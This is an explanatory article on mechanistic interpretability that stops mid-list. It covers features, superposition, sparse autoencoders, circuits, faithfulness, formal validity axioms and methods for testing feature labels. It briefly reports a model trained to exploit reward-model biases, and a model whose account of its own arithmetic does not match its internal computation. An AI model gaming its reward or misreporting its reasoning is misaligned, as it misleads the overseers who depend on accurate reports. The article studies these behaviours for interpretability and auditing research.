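# From plausible feature explanations to proof: showing that a neural network uses the right features on every input

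## Features, circuits and explanations of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behavior by describing its internal computation. These explanations usually name features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve in a picture or the fact that a sentence concerns Texas. For example, a researcher might say that an image classifier labels a photograph "car" because it has detected wheels with windows above them. Researchers check such explanations on a sample of inputs. It is much harder to determine whether an explanation also holds on inputs outside the sample, but anyone who means to rely on the network needs to know.

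### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough, and nobody decides in advance what any neuron should respond to.

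Sometimes a network's features are easy to identify after training. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 and found a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron corresponds to one feature, a curve at a particular orientation, and together the neurons cover all orientations.

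More generally, a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. Some directions in that space carry a meaning even when no single neuron does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) cites a well-known example from the vectors that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if gender were a direction. The paper also acknowledges that "feature" is hard to define exactly. A definition that allows any function of the input would count "cat plus car" as a feature, which seems wrong, while one limited to properties that people understand would exclude whatever a protein-folding network has discovered and chemists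 have not.

Unlike the curve detectors, many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers still disagree about how often single neurons have a meaning at all.

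The most likely cause of the mixing is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also produces a weak signal for its neighbours. Interference stays low as long as neighbours seldom appear together, so rare features are natural candidates for superposition, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. For the same reason, researchers are least likely to find these features by looking at neurons one at a time.

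A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature in the dictionary, and each f(x) is the strength of that feature on the given input. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features, so most of the f's are zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues rewrote the activations of 512 neurons as 4,096 features, many of which had a much clearer meaning than the neurons. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) later released some dictionaries with about a million entries for Google's Gemma 3 models. A larger dictionary does not necessarily contain the network's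 own features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that without a known right answer to compare against, nobody can verify whether the entries are genuine or a by-product of the reconstruction.

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can serve as a sparse substitute for the layer. This is more ambitious than describing what a set of activations contains, as a sparse autoencoder does. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) used transcoders to trace connections through layers whose dense, entangled neurons had made that impractical. The transcoders that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies to the Qwen-3 language models have 163,840 features each.

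### Circuits and interventions

A neural network's mechanism is the series of steps that takes it from input to output, which a list of features alone does not describe. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. For example, Olah and colleagues read from the weights of a car detector in InceptionV1 that window features excite it when they appear in the upper part of its field of view, and wheel features when they appear in the lower part. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly respond to dogs, so this circuit is also an example of superposition.

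Language models have circuits too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on that one prompt. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The model used these two steps and, at the same time, a shortcut that did not depend on them. Researchers who look closely often find more than one mechanism behind a single answer.

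The graph describes a replacement model built from transcoders, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. Researchers test such a hypothesis by changing something inside the original network and observing the result. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures the effect on the output. Lindsey and colleagues used variants of both methods. They set the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their original value, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features identified from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

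Results like these are much stronger evidence than a suggestive diagram, but they have limits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Also, after an ablation, later components can partly compensate for the damage, and how much they compensate varies from input to input.

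### Plausible and faithful explanations

All of these tools produce explanations that people find more or less convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausible explanations, which convince a human reader whether or not they are true of the network, from faithful ones, which describe what the network actually computes. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act confidently on reasons that the model never used.

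Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the network would already understand the network and not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their results would improve, even though the highlighted words played no part in the model's decisions.

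Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel paths. One estimates a rough total near 92, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That explanation is plausible, but it does not match what the researchers traced inside the model.

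Research on image classifiers gave an early warning about judging explanations by how plausible they look. A saliency map is a heat map that marks the pixels that mattered to an image's classification, and researchers often chose between methods for drawing these maps by how sensible the results looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps as they went. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

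When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers of trained networks, maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not, on any network or dataset tested. A few other methods fell in between. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomised, even though the positive and negative values in the map no longer bore any relation to the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained network, produced images strikingly similar to some of the maps. People expect the object in a photograph to be what matters, so they find a map that traces its outline convincing.

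*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the verdict on particular methods. It showed that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version in which each image holds several objects and only one determines the label. The broader warning has held up better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, collects reports that nearly every family of methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, has produced plausible explanations for random networks. Passing a randomisation test does not show that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what the network does with them.

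*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that only yields the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's, layer by layer. The word "faithful" ought to refer to explanations that meet the second, stricter standard. In practice, researchers assess faithfulness with indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that these measures rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

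### From tested inputs to all inputs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness "over some data distribution". The scope of an explanation is the set of inputs for which someone claims it holds. If the explanation holds on the tested inputs, its generality is the extent to which it also holds on the rest of that scope. "The network uses the right features" is a claim about the whole scope, while every experiment described so far covers only part of it. A test can occasionally cover every input, as when Lindsey and colleagues plotted their addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-word prompts, and no test will cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

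Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that their curve detectors detect curves, but still allowed for "some rare secondary case" in which the neurons respond to something else. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs. They suspect that the same mechanisms operate more widely, but say they cannot guarantee it. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that one bad case is enough to show that a method of explanation is unfaithful, whereas showing that it is faithful might mean checking the entire input space. They concluded that the field should stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or region of inputs.

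That advice is sensible for many purposes, but it is least reassuring when failures are rare and serious. Suppose a network uses the intended feature for all but one input in a million. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs has about a 1% chance of including even one exception, so the explanation will almost certainly pass. If the network is then run on a hundred million inputs, people should expect about a hundred exceptions. These matter little if each is a mislabelled holiday photograph, but if each is a missed tumour, they may account for most of the harm the network ever does, and the test will have revealed almost nothing about them.

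The exceptions are also unlikely to be scattered at random. Training has the least influence on how the network handles unusual inputs, so the network can use a different mechanism on them without hurting its average performance. Some inputs are out of distribution, meaning that they come from a different source than the training or test data, and a larger sample from the original source may never include them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the statistical point that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can disagree without limit on unobserved data.

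In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note on how transcoders can go wrong in this way, Olah (2025) calls "explanations we can really deeply trust" one of the deepest hopes of the field. Current methods are some distance from that. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They wrote that an audit with their tools would run a very significant risk of missing the computation that mattered for safety. They thought an audit that found nothing wrong should lower one's suspicion of a dangerous model only modestly.

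## Stating what "it uses the right features" claims

To test whether a network uses the right features, we first have to define "right" and "uses". To define "right", someone names the feature the network should rely on, such as the shape of a tumour rather than the make of the scanner. "Uses" is harder to define because it can mean at least five different things, each a stronger claim than the last.

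| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The network's activations carry the feature. | Nobody can recover the feature from the activations better than by guessing. |
| Effect | Changing the feature changes the output. | The output stays the same when researchers change the feature. |
| Sufficiency | The feature is enough to produce the output. | The output changes when researchers keep the feature and neutralise everything else. |
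| Exclusivity | No other feature or route does the same work. | Researchers find another route that produces the output or helps to. |
| Full generality | All of this holds on every input in the scope. | One input in the scope on which any of it fails. |

### From presence to exclusivity

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse. If the probe succeeds, it shows that information about refusal is present in that layer. It does not show that the layer plays any part in refusing, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. If the researchers then alter the activations and the model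 starts to refuse, they have shown that the activations affect refusal under the conditions they tested. They still do not know whether this is the only refusal mechanism, or whether it would work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

Papers differ on how much of this "represents" includes. In the working definition of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), which combines presence and effect, part of a model represents addition only if it is active whenever the model adds, and if removing it leaves the model unable to do sums it could do before. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a third condition, that researchers can make the network misrepresent the property. Patching information about the property into an input that lacks it should make the network more likely to treat the input as having the property.

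Suppressing a feature can change a network's output even when the feature normally contributes little to it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to give answers that suit known biases of reward models, the automated graders used in training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes, and the model named chocolate as the best ingredient to put in a soup. When the researchers suppressed the model's features for reward-model biases, the answer changed to "vegetables". In the attribution graph, however, the pathway from those features to the chocolate answer was weak, and ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, contributed more to it. The suppression experiment alone would therefore have overstated the role of the bias features.

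For sufficiency, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give a score that researchers can compute. If S is the set of components that supposedly carry the feature, then:

sufficiency of S = (average performance with everything outside S set to reference values) / (average performance of the whole network)

They also define a necessity score, which is the share of performance lost when S itself is set to reference values. Joshi and colleagues use "sufficient" more loosely, to mean that changing S is enough to shift the output on average. Neither the sufficiency score nor the necessity score establishes exclusivity. If two routes can each produce the answer alone, both get a high sufficiency score. A high necessity score makes a complete backup unlikely on typical inputs, but the model may still use a different route on unusual ones.

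Published wording often leaves the strength of a claim unclear. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret roughly half as asserting more than the evidence supported. They counted verbs such as "encodes" as causal, though some writers may not have meant them that way, so the figure measures ambiguity more than error.

### One case and every case

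A single case can establish that a model did something. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". So the model planned a rhyme in that poem, whether or not it does so in others.

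Such cases cannot establish that the model always plans its rhymes unless they cover every input in scope. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, either the transcoder lacked the relevant features or the model did not plan, and the researchers could not tell which. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the model always plans or sometimes improvises.

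The claim that a medical model never uses the make of the scanner covers every scan, just as an "always" claim would. Finding no exception in a thousand scans doesn't prove it, because a single exception among the remaining scans would refute it. "Never" is also harder to support case by case, because a tool that finds no trace of a feature may have missed it.

A neural network with known weights is a mathematical function, so researchers can sometimes deduce what it does on every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people can falsify an explanatory theory but never prove it true. That is correct for claims that rest on observed cases, but too pessimistic about neural networks.

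### The two-route network

The following network is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(a − c) + ReLU(b + c − 1)

Each ReLU is one neuron, and the output adds the two together.

| a | b | c | ReLU(a − c) | ReLU(b + c − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
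| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the top four rows y equals a, and in the bottom four it equals b. The algebra gives the same result, with c determining which neuron passes its input to y. When c = 0, the a-neuron computes ReLU(a) = a, and the b-neuron computes ReLU(b − 1) = 0 because b is never more than 1. When c = 1, the a-neuron computes ReLU(a − 1) = 0, and the b-neuron computes ReLU(b) = b.

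Suppose that c = 1 on only one input in 10,000, and that a and b are independent coin flips. A researcher who tests a thousand random inputs will probably never see c = 1. On the inputs they see, the a-neuron always equals a, flipping a flips the output, and silencing the b-neuron changes nothing, so the claim "the network uses a" passes every test. Yet when c = 1, the a-neuron is 0 whatever a is, and the output depends entirely on b. If a is the look of a tumour and b is the make of the scanner, the output on those inputs depends on the scanner, whatever the tumour looks like.

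Comparing outputs would miss half of these failures. In two of the bottom four rows, a and b are equal, so the explanation predicts the correct output for the wrong reason. The explanation is wrong on one input in 10,000, but the output differs from a on only one in 20,000. If performance means reproducing the original output, the a-neuron's sufficiency score is therefore 0.99995.

### What a testable claim has to fix

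Whether "the network uses a" is true depends on choices the sentence leaves open, such as which inputs it covers. The claim is exactly true of the inputs with c = 0 but false of the full set of eight. Barez and colleagues accordingly begin their evaluation protocol by asking researchers to specify the model, the layers, the behaviour and a test suite with clear criteria for success. Narrowing the scope is legitimate, but it only helps if someone can tell whether a new input falls inside it, which is possible for "inputs with c = 0" but not for "ordinary inputs".

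*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to judging such claims, gives an example of a claim broader than its evidence. McDougall and others reported in 2023 that the "main role" of one attention head in the language model GPT-2 Small was copy suppression, which means lowering the probability of a word that has already appeared. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. The supporting figure was 76.9% on a curated set of prompts. The guide considers this a strong result, but recommends stating the percentage and the prompts, and adding that nobody has characterised the remaining 23.1%.

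A claim also needs a level of description. The usual scheme comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the parts that carry the procedure out. Networks can agree on the problem and differ in procedure. For example,

y = a − ReLU(a + c − 1) + ReLU(b + c − 1)

gives the same output as the two-route network on all eight inputs. But when c = 1, it passes a through to the output and then cancels it, while the original blocks a at the start. No test of outputs can tell the two apart.

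According to *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, interpretability papers tend to drift up through these levels. Researchers find that certain heads matter when GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right person's name, which is a fact about parts. They call some of these heads "name-mover heads", which implies a procedure. Soon they write that the model "computes" the solution to a grammatical problem through this circuit, though each of these steps needs its own evidence.

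The claim also needs a tolerance, meaning how close a match has to be and how to measure it. "The output equals a" holds if the claim allows one error in 1,000 inputs, and fails if it allows one in 100,000. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and they extend it to include the choice of metric. A guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than a rough attempt to steer a model.

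Finally, a claim has to be about either the average or the worst case. The scores that Barez and colleagues define are averages, so a nearly perfect score is compatible with complete failure on a small group of inputs. An average also depends on how often each input occurs. If the two-route network were used where c = 1 half the time, "the output equals a" would go from almost always right to wrong on a quarter of inputs, even though the network hadn't changed. A worst-case claim would not depend on these frequencies. With all these choices made, a defensible claim might be: "On every input with c = 0, the a-neuron equals a, the b-neuron contributes nothing and the output equals a."

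### Axioms for a valid interpretation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) turns several of these choices into a formal definition. It treats an explanation as a human-readable program, and divides the program and the network into the same number of steps. Abstraction functions α turn the network's activations into the program's symbols, and concretisation functions γ turn symbols back into activations. The program is a valid interpretation if it meets four conditions at every step, each with probability at least 1 − ε over a stated distribution of inputs.

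| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program's state after running from the start, and the network's state at the same point |
| Component equivalence | The same two states, when the program runs only the latest step, starting from the network's own previous state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final output, before and after the program takes over every step so far |
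| Component replaceability | The network's final output, before and after the program takes over one step |

In symbols, prefix equivalence at step i is

Pr[ αᵢ(network's state after step i) = program's state after step i ] ≥ 1 − ε

The axioms about prefixes exist because small errors accumulate. If each of twenty steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on every input. Earlier evaluations often tested steps only one at a time.

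To estimate ε, researchers count how often each condition fails on test inputs and compute an upper bound with 95% confidence. Palumbo and colleagues did this for a small transformer they had trained on the logic problem 2-SAT. Each input was a formula with ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₃", and up to five true-or-false variables. The network had to determine whether some assignment of values makes every clause true, and it was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

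Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the network's first block parses the formula into clauses. The second block then tries assignments by brute force, which is feasible because five variables allow only 32 assignments. It has 34 neurons that matter, each of which responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active. The researchers described the neurons in two ways. In the simple description, a neuron fires if any of its assignments satisfies the formula. The more complex description uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to make a neuron less active.

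| Part of the explanation | Internal state wrong, at most | Final output changed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing into clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, simple description | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The simple description of the neurons matches the final output better but the internal state much worse, so anyone who tested only outputs would have preferred the explanation that describes the network's steps less accurately. The internal test is strict, since the program has to be right about all 34 neurons at once, but even the decision trees may fail it on nearly a fifth of formulas.

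The results also depend heavily on what counts as a match. The bound on parsing errors was 0.004% when "x or y" and "y or x" counted as the same clause, but 84.9% when the order also had to match. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a well-known explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. They found no mismatches when they treated internal states with the same later effects as equal. When they instead rounded the values at one step to one decimal place, the explanation failed on every input.

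The axioms allow rare exceptions because ε is a probability over a distribution. Suppose we explain the two-route network as "carry a forward, then output it", where α reads the a-neuron and γ sets that neuron to a and the b-neuron to 0. Each of the four conditions fails on at most one input in 20,000, so the explanation satisfies all the axioms with ε = 0.0001. For one part of the 2-SAT network, Palumbo and colleagues went beyond sampling and used the weights to show that, for any formula, the parser directs most of its attention within the right clause, apart from some harmless attention to an opening bracket in the first clause.

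Duplicated work causes a different problem. Suppose a network performs the same computation in two parallel places and the program is wrong about both. When researchers replace only one, the other still supplies the right value, so the output does not change and the error goes unnoticed. Palumbo and colleagues sketched a stronger axiom that covers replacing any combination of parts at once, but there is no efficient way to check it yet.

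### Criteria for a good explanation

Two explanations can both pass their tests and still contradict each other. *Evaluating Explanations* opens with a real case where separate teams studied networks trained on the same algebraic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wanted a principled way to choose between such explanations.

They start with four conditions that any mechanistic explanation must meet. It must concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist inside the network, trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output, and make predictions that could turn out false. On the two-route network, "The network uses a" meets all four conditions if the scope is c = 0. If the scope is all eight inputs, the claim is still falsifiable, but it is false.

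Among explanations that qualify, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend preferring those with more "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Some are familiar, such as internal consistency, accuracy on the data already collected and precise predictions. Others reward an explanation for connecting many observations or for appealing to general laws. They consider three virtues the most important for choosing between rivals:

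- **Simplicity**, which one can measure by the number of entities in the explanation, by the length of its description or by the length of the shortest program that generates it.
- **Fruitfulness**, the probability that the explanation assigns to data that were not available when someone devised it.
- **Being hard to vary**, which means that no small edit would improve the balance of accuracy and complexity, log(accuracy) − complexity.

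Fruitfulness is the closest of these to generality, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit analysis poorly on it. They also worry that explanations based on sparse autoencoders are too easy to vary, because researchers can always enlarge the dictionary or let more features be active without much justification.

The virtues can favour a false explanation when exceptions are rare. Suppose a researcher has a thousand inputs to the two-route network, all with c = 0. "The output is a" and "the output is a, unless c = 1, in which case it is b" fit these data equally well. The first is false, but it is shorter, so it scores higher on simplicity and on the formula for being hard to vary. Fruitfulness would favour the second, but only on inputs the researcher has not yet seen.

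The criteria become much more useful once an exception turns up. The researcher could keep the old explanation by listing that input as a special case, but would have to do the same for every new exception. The rule about c needs only one extra condition and correctly predicts all the remaining exceptions.

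## Testing whether a feature's label is accurate

In the two-route network, we knew what a, b and c stood for because we chose them. In a real network, someone has to work out what each feature responds to and label it, for example as "Colorado" or "words that start with S". Much of the later argument depends on these labels. If the label "tumour" is wrong, showing that a model relies on that feature does not show that it relies on tumours.

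A label predicts that a feature will be active when the input has a certain property and inactive otherwise. The label is inaccurate if the feature is active when the property is absent or inactive when it is present. Precision is the share of the feature's activations on which the property is present. Recall is the share of inputs with the property on which the feature is active. Researchers who look only at examples that activate a feature can estimate its precision but not its recall, because those examples exclude every input that has the property but doesn't activate the feature.

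### A procedure for testing a label

A thorough test has seven steps. Most of them guard against a mistake that researchers have made in practice.

1. Collect the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. These suggest a label but cannot test it, since the researcher will write the label to fit them.
2. Write the label before looking at more data, and make it narrow enough to fail. "Colorado" rules out a text about Utah, while "Colorado and related topics" rules out very little. Fixing the label early stops the researcher from stretching it to cover whatever turns up.
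3. Use the label to predict the feature's activations on fresh text. This catches labels that only fit accidents of the first examples. Some of the fresh text should clearly have the property, to measure recall, and some should nearly have it, to measure precision where mistakes are most likely.
4. Check weak activations as well as strong ones, by sampling from the feature's whole range. This catches second meanings that never reach the top of the list.
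5. Write new inputs meant to trigger the feature, including some that separate properties which usually occur together. If the strongest examples all mention both Colorado and skiing, write about tax law in Colorado and skiing in Norway. This catches labels that name the wrong property of the two.
6. Repeat the test on a different dataset. This catches labels that describe a peculiarity of the first dataset.
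7. Run the same procedure on a network with random weights. If its labels score just as well, then a high score is not evidence of anything that the trained network learned.

### Neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early reason to test labels on a second dataset in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of the language model that Google released in 2018. They took sentences from four sources, including Wikipedia, a collection of books and questions from Quora, and read the ones from each source that activated a given neuron most strongly. A neuron could appear to have one simple meaning in one source and a different, equally simple meaning in another. The same was true of mixtures of neurons.

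This happens partly because any one collection of text covers only a small part of possible English. Suppose a neuron responds to a complicated property that has no short name. The Wikipedia sentences that activate it most might all be sports results, while the top sentences from novels might all be angry dialogue. A researcher with only one of these collections would see a clear pattern and have no reason to doubt it, even after looking at more examples from that collection.

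### Automated labels and a stricter test

A large model has far too many neurons for people to label by hand. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used GPT-4 to label neurons in a smaller model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation at each token (a word or part of a word), and wrote a label for the neuron. It then used only the label to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The label's score was based on the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with 1 as a perfect score.

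They labelled all 307,200 neurons this way, and a little over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8. Even those scores were fairly generous, because half of the test passages activated the neuron strongly and the other half were random. A label could score well if it was only accurate enough to separate obvious cases from unrelated text.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether each neuron was active on all texts that referred to the concept named in its label, and on no others. They also intervened on the neurons to see whether information about the concept reached the model's output through them. Even the labels to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect that the labels implied.

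This result was due partly to the neurons and only partly to GPT-4. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, no short label will pass such a test, however good the labeller. Many researchers therefore turned to the features of sparse autoencoders, which were supposed to have one meaning each.

### Features that skip cases their label covers

Labels for autoencoder features can also be inaccurate. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word. Every word's first letter is known, so anyone can measure a feature's recall. In an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model, they found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on many words that start with S, but not on "short".

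The autoencoder had a separate feature for the word "short", and this had absorbed the information about the first letter. The training objective explains why. Suppose the network's activation for "short" is the sum of a direction for "starts with S" and a direction for the word itself:

x = d(S) + d(short)

The autoencoder could reconstruct this activation with two active features, one for d(S) and one for d(short). But "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can instead learn a single feature with direction d(S) + d(short) and reconstruct the activation just as accurately. Because the objective penalises active features, training favours a general feature that stays inactive wherever a more specific one is available.

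Reading the strongest examples will never reveal such a gap, since they all do start with S. The feature has high precision but imperfect recall, and the inputs it misses seem arbitrary to anyone who trusts the label. Someone who used a "threat of violence" feature to detect threats could miss those common enough to have their own feature. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size of the autoencoder or the strength of the penalty did not solve the problem. The practical remedy is to collect inputs that certainly have the property and check whether the feature is active on each.

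### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by randomising a network's weights, and the same control works for labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, then labelled and scored the features automatically. These features scored about as well as those from trained models, across model sizes and layers.

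The labels for a random network's features can still be accurate. Even with random weights, a network gives the same word similar activations each time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature that reliably responds to that word. The label "the word 'Tuesday'" may then have excellent precision and recall, but it describes a pattern in the text that the activations preserve without any training.

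An accurate label is therefore weak evidence that a network learned the property, especially if the property is as simple as the presence of a word. A fairer measure is how much higher the scores are for the trained network than for the random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and recommends statistically testing every such finding against explicit alternative hypotheses.

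### The 2026 dispute over single neurons

Researchers moved to autoencoders because they believed neurons were too tangled to label. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) weakened that belief by showing that the neurons of language models are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. In October, Nick Cammarata rejected it altogether in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, had worked on both *Zoom In* and OpenAI's automated labels, so the essay was a change of opinion.

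Its best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be negative or positive, and Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole" of the neuron. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. By comparison, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the least strict measure in the 2023 OpenAI project.

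Some of this difference comes from better tools and newer models, and some from what counts as one job. Cammarata writes that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on "what you view as 'one thing'". A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines of the period. Those activations count as errors if the label is "the Titanic", but as successes if it is "the Titanic and things connected with it". The looser label is much harder to refute, though it isn't wrong, so a figure like 90% means little without a fixed limit on how loose the labels can be.

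Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron comes to respond to things related to what it already detects as training proceeds. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might have called it polysemantic. Its training history explains why it responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", but a label still has to mention both.

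The essay also reinterprets the classic examples from InceptionV1. Cammarata and Olah had found the circuit that spreads a car feature across dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination, and regards it as ordinary generalisation. When Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

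The neuron for cats and the fronts of cars has a new label too. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share. Both labels fit the photographs in the old dataset, so more examples from it cannot show which label is right, but new inputs can. If "V shape" is right, the neuron should respond to a suitable V without a cat or car, and it should not respond to a cat whose V is hidden.

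In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supplied the measurements that the essay lacked. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers then tested in three ways:

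- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
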